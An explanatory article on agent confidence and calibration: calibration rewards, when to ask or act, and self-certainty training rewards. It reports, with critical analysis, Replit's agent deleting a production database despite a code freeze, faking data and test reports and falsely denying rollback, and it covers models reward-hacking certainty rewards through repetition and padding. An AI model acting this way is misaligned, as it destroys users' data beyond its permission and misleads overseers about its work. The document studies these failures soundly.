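Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the stated confidence as a fraction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a correct answer and a wrong answer both earn 0 if the stated confidence is 0%. An agent that is right 10% of the time but states 90% confidence earns −0.63 on average, so it would earn more by giving any wrong answer with 0% confidence.

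Their own design, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), keeps the two outcomes apart:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂q²

A correct answer earns at least 1, and a wrong one earns at most 0. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on NQ, which was in its training data, and on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 questions that was not.

| | NQ: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
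|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Penalty with λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The agent trained with λ = 1 has by far the best calibration and discrimination, so anyone choosing by ECE or AUROC alone would have picked it, but it answers only about half as many NQ questions correctly. Its NQ scores match those of an agent that states 100% confidence on about 31% of the questions, gets 22% right, and states 0% on all the others. It seems to have given up on more than two thirds of the questions, which made its failures easy to predict.

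MSCR improved calibration without this loss of accuracy. Xuan and colleagues credit the strict separation between correct and wrong answers, but the penalty with λ = 1/3 also separates them, since a correct answer earns at least 2/3. If β₁ and β₂ both equal 0.5, the two rewards are equivalent, because MSCR is 1.5 times the reward with λ = 1/3. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the agent no longer earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. With β₂ twice β₁, for example, an agent with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating 33%.

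The larger models improved as well, but after MSCR training ECE was still between 0.24 and 0.33 on the two datasets used for training.

The researchers next replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with live web search. For the 3B agent rewarded only for its answers, accuracy on SimpleQA-verified rose from 34.8% to 76.2%, but average confidence barely changed, from about 96% to about 97%. On the live web, agents trained with MSCR were about as accurate as those rewarded only for their answers, and better calibrated. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was better with MSCR for the 3B model (0.82 against 0.66) but worse for Qwen3-4B (0.77 against 0.83).

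A separate mathematics agent trained with the same reward had an ECE of 0.057 on MATH-500, compared with 0.151 for an agent trained without the confidence reward. On the two AIME sets, its ECE was still above 0.5. All of these tests had short answers that a computer could check. *DualStake* (2026) extends this kind of training to agents that write research answers from many sources, and has them state their confidence in the evidence separately from their confidence in the answer.

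### When to act, search or ask

An agent's confidence matters most when it has to choose between acting and getting help. Suppose that asking the user costs 1, in time and annoyance, and a wrong action costs 10. If e is the chance of error, acting costs 10e on average, so the agent should ask whenever

10e > 1, or e > 10%

Suppose an error causes a loss of 10 units and asking for help causes a loss of 1. An agent with a 30% chance of error should ask, because acting would lose 3 units on average. If it estimates that chance at 5%, it expects to lose only 0.5 units and acts. Over 100 such decisions, it loses 300 units on average, compared with 100 if it had asked each time. An agent that estimated the chance at 15% would also be badly wrong, but it would still ask.

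The 10% threshold assumes that the user's answer removes all doubt. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember users' preferences, treats users' answers as possibly wrong. If an agent simply follows the answer and 5% of answers are wrong, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5, and the threshold rises to 15%. An agent that weighs the answer against what it already knows can do better, so asking may be worthwhile below 15% too.

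The agent might also search before it asks. Suppose a search costs 0.2. In 60% of cases it settles the matter and leaves a 5% chance of error. In the other 40% it returns related but useless pages, and the chance of error is 50%. An agent that can tell the difference acts in the good cases and asks in the bad ones, at an average cost of

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.9

This average loss is slightly lower than that of asking straight away. But an agent that becomes confident after every search will always act, with an average loss of 0.2 + 10 × 0.23 = 2.5. It would have done better to ask at the start, even though searching lowered its chance of error from 30% to 23%.

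Agents are often less accurate when they search again. On 288 questions about recent changes, such as who now holds an office, Kale found that GPT-5 was right 81% of the time after one search and 69% after two. This is probably because the model tends to search again on harder questions, not because the second search causes errors. A well-calibrated agent should still be less confident after needing two searches.

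If nobody is available to answer, the agent can abstain, which leaves the job undone. If an undone job counts as a loss of 4 and an error as a loss of 10, the agent should act only when its chance of error is below 40%.

These thresholds change with the stakes, so Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed confidence cut-offs in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and subtracts the effort of answering. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-set cut-offs. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison, but also considers whether the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards. In one test, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically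 to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

When an agent asks a question also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that value-of-information theories all predict this. For example, asking whether to delete a file is more useful before the agent deletes it than after.

### Hard tasks and vague requests

Asking the user a question helps only if the user knows something the agent needs. An agent may have low confidence because the request is vague, as with "find me a shirt", or because the task is hard, as when the agent struggles to operate the shop's website. The user can name a colour but probably can't help with the website.

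*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has the agent give two ratings at every step. Action confidence is how sure the agent is that its next action will bring it closer to finishing the task. Request uncertainty is 0 for a complete request and 1 for one that lacks critical details, and the agent must ask for clarification if this rating reaches 0.5. The June 2026 study removed details from half the tasks in the WebShop shopping test and the ALFWorld household test. If the agent asked for clarification on one of these incomplete tasks, it received the full request.

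The table compares this method with a single confidence rating. F1 combines the share of the agent's requests for clarification that were needed (precision) with the share of vague tasks on which it asked (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| F1, one rating → two ratings | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 → 0.151 | 0.367 → 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 → 0.614 | 0.771 → 0.722 |
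| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 → 0.756 | 0.087 → 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 → 0.505 | 0.433 → 0.639 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 → 0.250 | 0.299 → 0.722 |

The gains are large, but the starting point was low. An agent that asked on every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. In the shopping test, only GLM-4.7 scored higher. GPT-5.1 asked on about one in ten vague shopping tasks, even with the new instructions.

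Separating the ratings may not explain the whole gain. The new prompt also told agents to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, which alone could have led them to ask more questions. The vague requests were also artificial, and a real user who leaves out a colour may not care which one they get.

The ratings meant different things in different models. Raising the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek's F1 on household tasks from 0.722 to 0.878 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.638 to 0.071. An operator would have to set the threshold separately for each model.

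Action confidence had a similar weakness. GPT-5.1 was overconfident with every method on every test, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66, but its last rating often separated successful runs from failed ones. With a single rating, the AUROC was 0.861 on WebShop and 0.849 on ALFWorld, but only 0.424 on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. The paper concludes that such ratings can help rank runs but need recalibration before they can be used as probabilities. In the cost example, an operator with past results could find the confidence level above which fewer than 10% of actions went wrong and have the agent ask below it.

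Even the ranking can be misleading. One common score multiplies the confidence ratings from all steps and takes a root to adjust for the number of ratings. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.1's AUROC with this score was 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the method. When random numbers replaced the ratings, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and the score tends to fall with length even when the ratings are random.

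Extra ratings may also distract the agent from its work. Across all models and tests, the average success rate was 28.6% with one rating, 27.8% when agents could also see their earlier ratings, and 27.0% with two ratings. The paper attributes the decline to the longer instructions, but with 100 tasks per model and test, differences this small could be due to chance.

### Low confidence as a trigger for reflection

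An agent that doubts its next action can also reconsider it before asking for help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the agent states its confidence in each action and the reason for it, and both stay in its record for later steps. If its confidence is below a threshold, it generates three new proposals that must address the concerns it just stated. It then chooses the action with the highest combined score for confidence and agreement among the three. If that score is still too low, it rereads the full history of the run and tries again.

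| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence signal | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Several samples, most common answer | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The method did better than reflecting or sampling more, so the confidence ratings seem to have helped direct the extra effort where it was useful. The paper reports that the method corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. Those figures match the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld only if both are percentages of all tasks.

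A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance between success and resource use. At 0.95, the agent rechecked even trivial steps, and resource use rose steeply. The researchers found these values by experiment, so a threshold of 0.9 does not mean a 10% chance of error.

Reflection usually raised confidence, often more in failed runs than in successful ones. Confidence in successful runs tended to start high and had less room to rise, but the paper also describes agents convincing themselves of a plan based on something false, which it calls "Delusional Confirmation". Once confidence is above the threshold, nothing triggers another check. Choosing the best-scoring of three proposals also favours those with inflated confidence, as in the optimizer's curse.

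Keeping a record of doubts improved calibration even without reflection. On ALFWorld, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the last rating was 0.306 for the ordinary agent, 0.109 for an agent that only kept its ratings and reasons in view, and 0.174 for the full method. The agent that only kept the record succeeded on 65.7% of tasks, barely more than the ordinary agent, so better calibration did little to improve its success rate.

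### Forecasts that were too cautious

An agent can also ask too often. With the same losses as before, an agent that has a 5% chance of error but estimates it at 15% will ask, and so loses 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.5. The net loss of 0.5 is much smaller than the overconfident agent's 2 per decision, but an agent that handles mostly easy tasks could incur it many times a day.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a related fault in a forecasting agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasting company FutureSearch had experts audit 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, including one on whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which gives 1.34 million. It then dismissed the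 ratio as "unstable across cycles" and put the chance at 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

In October 2025, the agent also gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of the year. It had identified the likely route, an American resolution endorsing America's own peace plan, and a precedent for it. The Council adopted such a resolution in November. The agent also noted that escalation creates pressure to talk, but gave a 10% chance that the American or Venezuelan government would confirm direct contact. Trump called Maduro in November.

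In Schwarz's fourth example, by contrast, the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% by the end of the year, but the peso lost about 5%. The agent had written seven paragraphs on the case for such a fall and one bullet point on the election result that prevented it, so the error looks like ordinary overconfidence.

The other three are weak evidence of a general habit. The auditors started from the agent's worst forecasts, and even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen. The agent's reasoning was also less decisive than it looks in hindsight. An estimate of 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold, so it supports a probability somewhat above 50%, not near certainty. Giving an 8% chance to something that happened also means giving a 92% chance that it wouldn't, which many people would call overconfident.

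The examples show that an agent's final number can disagree with its own analysis, so users should read both. Schwarz calls such cases rare and doesn't say how many of the 130 forecasts were too cautious. To find out whether the agent leans towards caution, one would have to count how often the events happened across all its forecasts of around 10%, including the good ones.

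## Coding agents that destroyed data on unchecked assumptions

An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low will not ask before running a destructive command it wrongly believes is safe. In July 2025, users of two coding agents reported losing data to such commands within days of each other. Neither agent stated a probability, so readers must infer its assumptions from its commands and messages.

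### The Replit database

Replit's AI agent builds and runs software from plain-language instructions, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app with it for nine days when it deleted his database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows the episode through his dated posts. On 12 July he was enthusiastic, partly because Replit tested its own work. By 18 July he was complaining that it hid bugs behind invented data and false test reports.

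Lemkin had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission, but the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable (SFist, 2025), so the agent's own account is not the only evidence that it happened.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands after "panicking in response to empty queries", as Fortune (2025) summarised its answer. If that is accurate, its evidence of a problem was that some queries had returned no data. A query can come back empty because no record matches, because it went to the wrong table or database, or because the data is gone. Counting the records in the main tables would have helped to distinguish these cases, and checking which database the next command would affect would have shown that it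 was the live one. Complying with the freeze would have been even simpler, since the agent only had to show Lemkin the command and wait.

The order of events is uncertain too. One of Lemkin's first posts about the loss raised the possibility that the database had disappeared between two sessions. If so, the empty queries could have been a result of the deletion rather than the reason for it. A full record of the commands might settle this, but The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence. Even the reported size of the loss, more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, comes from the agent's message, according to Tom's Hardware. The same agent had filled another database with 4,000 fictional people.

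The agent then told Lemkin that his data was gone for good. By his 19 July account, it said that Replit's rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases, and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses, so reading it would have exposed the error. The agent was too pessimistic about recovery, but it was still overconfident because it presented a guess as a fact. A user who believed it might have started rebuilding the database by hand. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* reported that the work was irrevocably deleted, which Lemkin's post contradicts.

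Lemkin had also misjudged his code freeze. It was a request in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the code and the database. On 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a security company, was trying out vibe coding with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to another folder, "anuraag_xyz project". He had set up the working folder for experiments, which limited what he could lose.

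The agent found that it could not rename a folder while working inside it, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran a command to create the folder one level up, outside its working folder, and continued as if the command had succeeded. It then ran a command to move everything, saw that the subfolders were still in place, and moved them one by one. Gupta searched for the new folder and could not find it, and the old one was empty. According to LatestLY, when he asked the agent to put the files back, it tried to move them out of a folder that did not exist. He did not report recovering any of them.

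Most reports attribute the loss to a failed attempt to create a folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarises Gupta's account, with the caution that these are his allegations. In that account, the folder was never created, so Windows treated its name as a new file name, gave that name to each file in turn, and overwrote the previous file each time. Gupta published a log of the session, but he also wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows commands and had produced this analysis with the help of AI.

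Programmers on Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage reproduces, found problems with Gupta's account. If each file had overwritten the last, one file should have survived under the folder's name, but one reader could not see it in the output. Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a name that isn't a folder. If so, the files should have stayed where they were. A third claimed that the move command creates a missing folder, so the files should have been inside it. None of these explanations fits both of Gupta's observations, that the old folder was empty and that there was no new one. The log shows which commands the agent issued and that it treated them as successful, but what happened to the files remains unexplained.

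Before moving any files, the agent could have checked the exit code of the command meant to create the new folder. A code of 0 means the command finished normally, and any other value signals a problem. The agent could also have listed the folder's contents. It wrote several times that it could see only files inside its working folder. If that was true, the listing might have failed, which would have been a reason not to send the only copy of the files there. Copying the files, confirming that the copies existed and only then deleting the originals would have protected them whichever explanation is right.

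Agents also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a successful command failed. A user of the code editor Cursor reports in *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did* that its agent repeats commands that have already worked, often after moving or renaming files. The user suspects that the command's output sometimes doesn't reach the model. Looking at the files after each step corrects both mistakes, so it would have been a better general rule for Gemini CLI than doubting every command.

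### Explanations given afterwards

Both agents apologised at length. The Replit agent called the deletion a catastrophic error of judgement and rated its severity on a 100-point scale at Lemkin's request. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that the agent had described itself as lazy and deceptive even before the deletion. Gemini CLI wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically" and that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence".

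The agent wrote "I panicked" after Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. Human writing contains many confessions that follow accusing questions like this, so a model can produce one whether or not anything like panic affected its earlier output. An engineer who wrote the same words would be reporting a memory of a state that came before the act. The agent was assessing itself in human terms, as a model does when it forecasts two weeks for a ten-minute job.

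One programmer in the Hacker News thread described a simple way to see this, by writing a false history in which the assistant did something odd and then asking the model why it did it. He said the model will give a reason, such as wanting to test whether the user was paying attention. The model cannot be remembering a motive, because it never did the thing. His report is informal, but it fits the earlier finding that models have no explicit way to tell their own words from words that someone else supplied.

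Another programmer in the thread defended asking the model for an explanation anyway, because it can read the whole session much faster than a person can and sometimes receives information that the user's software does not display. This is a good reason to use the model's answer as a guide to the log. Someone can check a claim such as "I ran this command after that query." Gemini CLI's statement that the folder creation "likely failed silently" is a hypothesis about the log that could be right, but the phrase "gross incompetence" adds no information about what happened.

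Developers could test part of the explanation that the agent "panicked in response to empty queries." They could restore the session to the moment before the deletion and run it many times, with empty results in half of the runs and normal results in the other half. If the agent deleted the database much more often after empty results, those results would be part of the cause, but the experiment would not show that the model panicked.

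The same caution applies to the charge that the agent lied. Lemkin and several news reports described the false data and the false statement about rollback as a cover-up, but the agent lied only if it had the right answer and withheld it. In his reply, Masad stressed the need for proper internal documentation, which suggests that the agent may have lacked the relevant page. If so, its claim about rollback was an unfounded guess. The invented test reports are harder to excuse this way, but the published material doesn't show what information the agent had when it wrote them.

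### What a few incidents can't establish

These two incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents destroy data. If one session in 100,000 ended in a serious deletion, a service with a million sessions a month would produce ten such stories a month, enough to make the problem look common. If the rate were one in 1,000 and most users had backups, the public might hear of about as many. Users post about spectacular losses but rarely about uneventful sessions, and nobody has published the total number of sessions needed to calculate a rate. Measured rates of false completion reports can't substitute for it, since most false reports involve no data loss.

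People also delete production databases, and there is no comparison between these two incidents and the work of programmers who had the same access. The causes are also uncertain, because a single run cannot separate the effect of the model from the effects of the instructions, the surrounding software and chance.

Some reports are too incomplete to establish even what happened. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user called _Z11 blames a command generated by Google's coding tool for emptying the files and says the Undo button did nothing. Someone replied on Google's forum that the problem could not be reproduced and asked for the exact prompt, the version and any logs.

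Lemkin's is a single case, but it is well documented and shows that an agent doing development work could delete live data. A company can correct that without knowing how often such deletions happen or what caused this one.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the agent

Replit apps had used a single database for both development and live data, according to Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters*, a summary of The Register's follow-up. Masad announced that Replit would separate the two automatically and was building staging environments, where users can try a change before it reaches the live app. Once the databases are separate, an agent that misreads an empty query can damage only the development copy, unless it has another way to reach the live one.

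Fortune also reports plans for better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change code. Such a mode would enforce a freeze like Lemkin's, which the agent had only been instructed to follow. Masad also pointed to one-click restoration of a whole project. Replit already had backups, and the harm came from an agent that denied they would work, so users must be able to find the restore button without asking the agent. SFist adds that Masad offered Lemkin a refund. The engineer and writer Vanlightly concludes from the two incidents that developers should plan for recovery from the start, because both agents broke something and then could not repair it.

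Asking a person to confirm each dangerous command also helps, but less than it might seem to, because a command can delete more than the folder it names. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, another Cursor user describes a delete command that named a particular folder. By the user's account, Windows misinterpreted the command's quotation marks, treated the root of the drive as the target and deleted its contents, and the user had to reinstall the system. Cursor's log shows that two of the folders it was monitoring disappeared 13 and 22 minutes after the command. That timing is consistent with a long deletion across the drive, but the explanation about quotation marks is the user's own diagnosis.

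The user asks Cursor to require confirmation and to block deletions aimed at the top of a drive, a home folder or a whole workspace. Confirmation alone might not have prevented the deletion, because a person reading the command would have seen the intended folder's name. A filter that checked the same text could fail for the same reason. It would have to check the target as Windows would interpret it. Alternatively, the agent could run under an account without permission to delete anything outside the project. The user also found that Cursor's list of files deleted by AI had no entry for the incident, because it records only deletions made with the editor's own delete tool in projects under version control.

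People also get tired of approving commands. In the Hacker News thread, one programmer said he approves every command by hand while running two or three sessions at once, and still works much faster than before. Another replied that nobody has time for that and recommended giving the agent a separate copy of the project.

Confining an agent to one folder (sandboxing) would not have saved Gupta's files, because they were in the folder the agent was allowed to change. He needed a copy the agent could not touch. Many programmers save a version of their project with Git, a version-control program, before each request to an agent. But by default Git keeps the saved versions in a hidden folder inside the project, where an agent can delete them too, so some participants in the thread also send every version to another machine.

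One user described an agent that deleted a source file by mistake, noticed, and ran a command to undo the deletion. He thought it was the wrong command, but it restored the file because he had told the agent to save a version after every step. Saved versions can't undo every mistake, such as a faulty change that exposes private data. Restoring the old code fixes the vulnerability but doesn't make the data private again.

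## Training a model to be certain

The Replit and Gemini agents acted on assumptions that nobody had checked. Some training methods reward a language model for being certain of its answers and deliberately don't check whether those answers are right.

These methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct, so someone has to supply solutions or write tests. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid that work and to train models on tasks that have no answer key. Measuring a model's certainty takes very little computation, and at the start of training certainty is often higher for right answers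 than for wrong ones. Rewarding certainty could therefore make right answers more common without anyone having to identify them.

### Two rewards that need no answer key

Zhao, Kang and colleagues call their method Intuitor. Its reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from being equal. For an answer of T words and a vocabulary of V words:

self-certainty = (1/T) × Σ D over all positions in the answer

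D = −(1/V) × Σ log(V × pⱼ) over all words j in the vocabulary

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's own. It is 0 when every word is equally likely. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

D = −(ln 2.8 + 3 × ln 0.4) / 4 = 0.43

If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, D rises to 2.08. A two-word answer with one distribution of each kind has a self-certainty of 1.25.

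Most of the score comes from the words the model gives very low probabilities. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 give a D of 1.27, compared with 0.43 in the first example, even though the two most likely words are tied. D also has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the probabilities of the unlikely words approach zero.

A related reward uses majority voting. The model answers the same question several times, the most common final answer counts as correct, and every answer that matches it earns 1. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what a round of this training would do if it ran to completion. If a share p of the answers match the majority, then

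new share = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With β = 1, a share of 40% grows to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. He and colleagues call this sharpening, and it does not depend on whether the majority answer is right.

Sharpening can raise both accuracy and overconfidence. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time on each of ten questions. That answer is right on six questions, and on the other four, the right answer appears 20% of the time. The model's average accuracy is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most common answer, so its accuracy rises to 60%. A user could have got the same accuracy without sharpening by sampling the original model many times and taking the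 majority answer. Before sharpening, the level of agreement among the model's answers was 60%, which matched how often the majority answer was right. After sharpening, agreement is 100% but accuracy is only 60%, so the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points if agreement is used as its confidence.

### What Intuitor gained

Intuitor appeared in May 2025. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without the answers. The table compares the resulting model with the same model trained with other rewards. The first two tests cover mathematics, LiveCodeBench covers writing programs, and CRUXEval covers predicting a program's output.

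| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which the training did not include. Random rewards made the model much worse, so self-certainty must have carried useful information.

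Some of the improvement was in how the models presented their answers. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had often responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It probably could already do much of the arithmetic and learned to produce a usable answer. In one programming example, the 3B model returned the unfilled template it had been given, both before training and after 20 updates, but wrote a correct program by the 40th.

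Training a model to be certain also raised its self-certainty on both right and wrong answers, but self-certainty then distinguished the two better than it did after training on correct answers. The increase on wrong answers is a reason not to read self-certainty as the probability that an answer is right.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues found two ways to break the method. In one test, a frozen copy of the original model calculated the rewards. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. The extra text raised the score, and accuracy collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, where an intervention changes the measure without improving the goal. The behavior did not appear in that test when the current version of the model calculated the rewards.

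In the other test, the researchers increased self-certainty directly. Intuitor normally uses it only to compare answers to the same question:

weight = (self-certainty of the answer − group average) / group standard deviation

When answers are weighted by their scores relative to one another, scores of 10, 11 and 12 produce the same weights as 20, 21 and 22, so becoming equally more certain about every answer is not rewarded. Direct optimization does not compare answers and changes the probabilities in whatever way raises the score. Accuracy rose at first because certainty and correctness initially went together, but then the model collapsed. This is another case of causal Goodhart, since sharper probabilities raise the score regardless of the answer's content.

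Relative weighting delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Intuitor's main runs lasted only 58 updates, about one pass through the problems. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar setup for 340 updates. Accuracy peaked early, and by the end it was 0% on GSM8K for both the 1.5B and the 3B model. The 1.5B model's answers had shrunk from about 990 tokens to about 100 by the 60th update, and it chose nearly every word with almost complete certainty.

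This is extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary answers, the more certain ones were more often right, but training pushed certainty so high that this no longer held. The formula does not itself favour short answers, and answers had grown longer in the original Intuitor runs.

### Five rewards and their failures

He and colleagues compared five rewards on another small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems.

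| Reward | What it measures | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Probabilities of all words in the answer, multiplied together | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the words in the answer | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Average concentration of the next-word probabilities | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | Average divergence from equal probabilities | Gradual decline |
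| Majority vote | Whether the final answer matches the most common one | Gradual decline |

The first failure is that the model can raise its reward by leaving out the reasoning. An answer's score is the product of its words' probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-word answer scores 0.00003.

Averaging removes that incentive but rewards padding. Suppose an answer has 20 words with a probability of 0.5 each. If the model adds 80 repeated words at 0.99, the average (geometric mean) probability rises from 0.50 to 0.86, although the answer is no better. In an extreme case, Zhao, Kang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for low entropy, and it ended up writing the same character in response to every prompt.

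He and colleagues suggest that self-certainty kept working longer because it sharpens the probabilities less strongly. That can't be the full explanation, because self-certainty is also an average over words, so repetition should raise it too. Majority voting doesn't depend on the wording, so shortening or padding an answer doesn't by itself increase the reward.

Voting rewards agreement on a wrong answer as much as agreement on a right one, so a model that answered 7 to every question would earn the full reward. In runs by He and colleagues, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Joarder and colleagues used a version that rewards each answer according to the share of other answers that agree with it. Their model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 0.0% between updates 120 and 140, as it wrote long texts that mostly ended in the same answer. This is also extremal Goodhart,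 because agreement near 100% no longer indicated that an answer was right.

Sharpening alone can't explain such a fall. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the most common answer to each question never changes. In that case, accuracy on the training questions would level off at the share of questions where that answer was correct, as in the example with ten questions. For accuracy to reach zero, training must also have replaced majority answers that were correct with wrong ones.

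The researchers varied four training settings, including the number of answers per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. They conclude that the limit is fundamental, although they tested only fairly small models.

A model can also become more certain without any reward for certainty. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) explains how this happens when models train repeatedly on their own text. If the text were an exact sample of what the model might write, training on it would leave certainty unchanged on average. But the usual sampling method drops the least likely words, so each round trains the model on text that is more predictable than its full distribution would produce. This makes the model more certain, so it loses even more variety in the next round.

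### When training still helped

He et al. also trained the model on one problem at a time. Across 25 problems, the model's top answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse in only three. In the other 22, training only made the model more certain of its original top answer.

Training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse over 600 updates, but training on 512 or more did. The model trained on 32 problems also moved only about half as far from the original model as the one trained on 512. The researchers think that training on a few problems changes the model's behaviour locally, while training on many changes it everywhere. This makes the method more suitable for test-time training, in which a model practises on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. Test-time training on the 40 problems of AMC23, a mathematics competition, improved accuracy on those problems and on a second competition.

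Training helped even when the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of its wrong answers but did better on the two competitions. It can't have learned the correct mathematics from these rewards, so the gain probably came from something more general, such as finishing answers in the right format or sampling fewer unlikely words.

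*Phantom Gains* (2026) tested whether self-training helps with problems that a model almost never solves. Models trained on their own answers learned to solve 0 to 2 such problems per run, compared with 8 to 11 for models trained on a teacher's answers. Choosing the training examples by the answer key instead of by majority vote made little difference. Neither method can select a correct solution if the model never produces one.

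### Combined rewards and early stopping

Joarder and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by combining self-certainty with voting. They standardised the two rewards separately and gave them equal weight, so that the reward with larger values would not dominate. They also penalised changes to the 2% of words that contributed most to the loss of variety.

| Share of peak GSM8K accuracy left at the end | Self-certainty alone | Both rewards plus penalty | Correct answers |
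|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 340 updates | 0.0% | 88.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 340 updates | 0.0% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 240 updates | 0.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 200 updates | 80.9% | 97.8% | 99.0% |

Without the penalty, the combination only delayed the collapse. In the smallest model, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between updates 240 and 260. Both rewards come from the model, and a short, fixed response that always ends in the same answer satisfies both. Each result in the table comes from a single run, and a longer run might still collapse.

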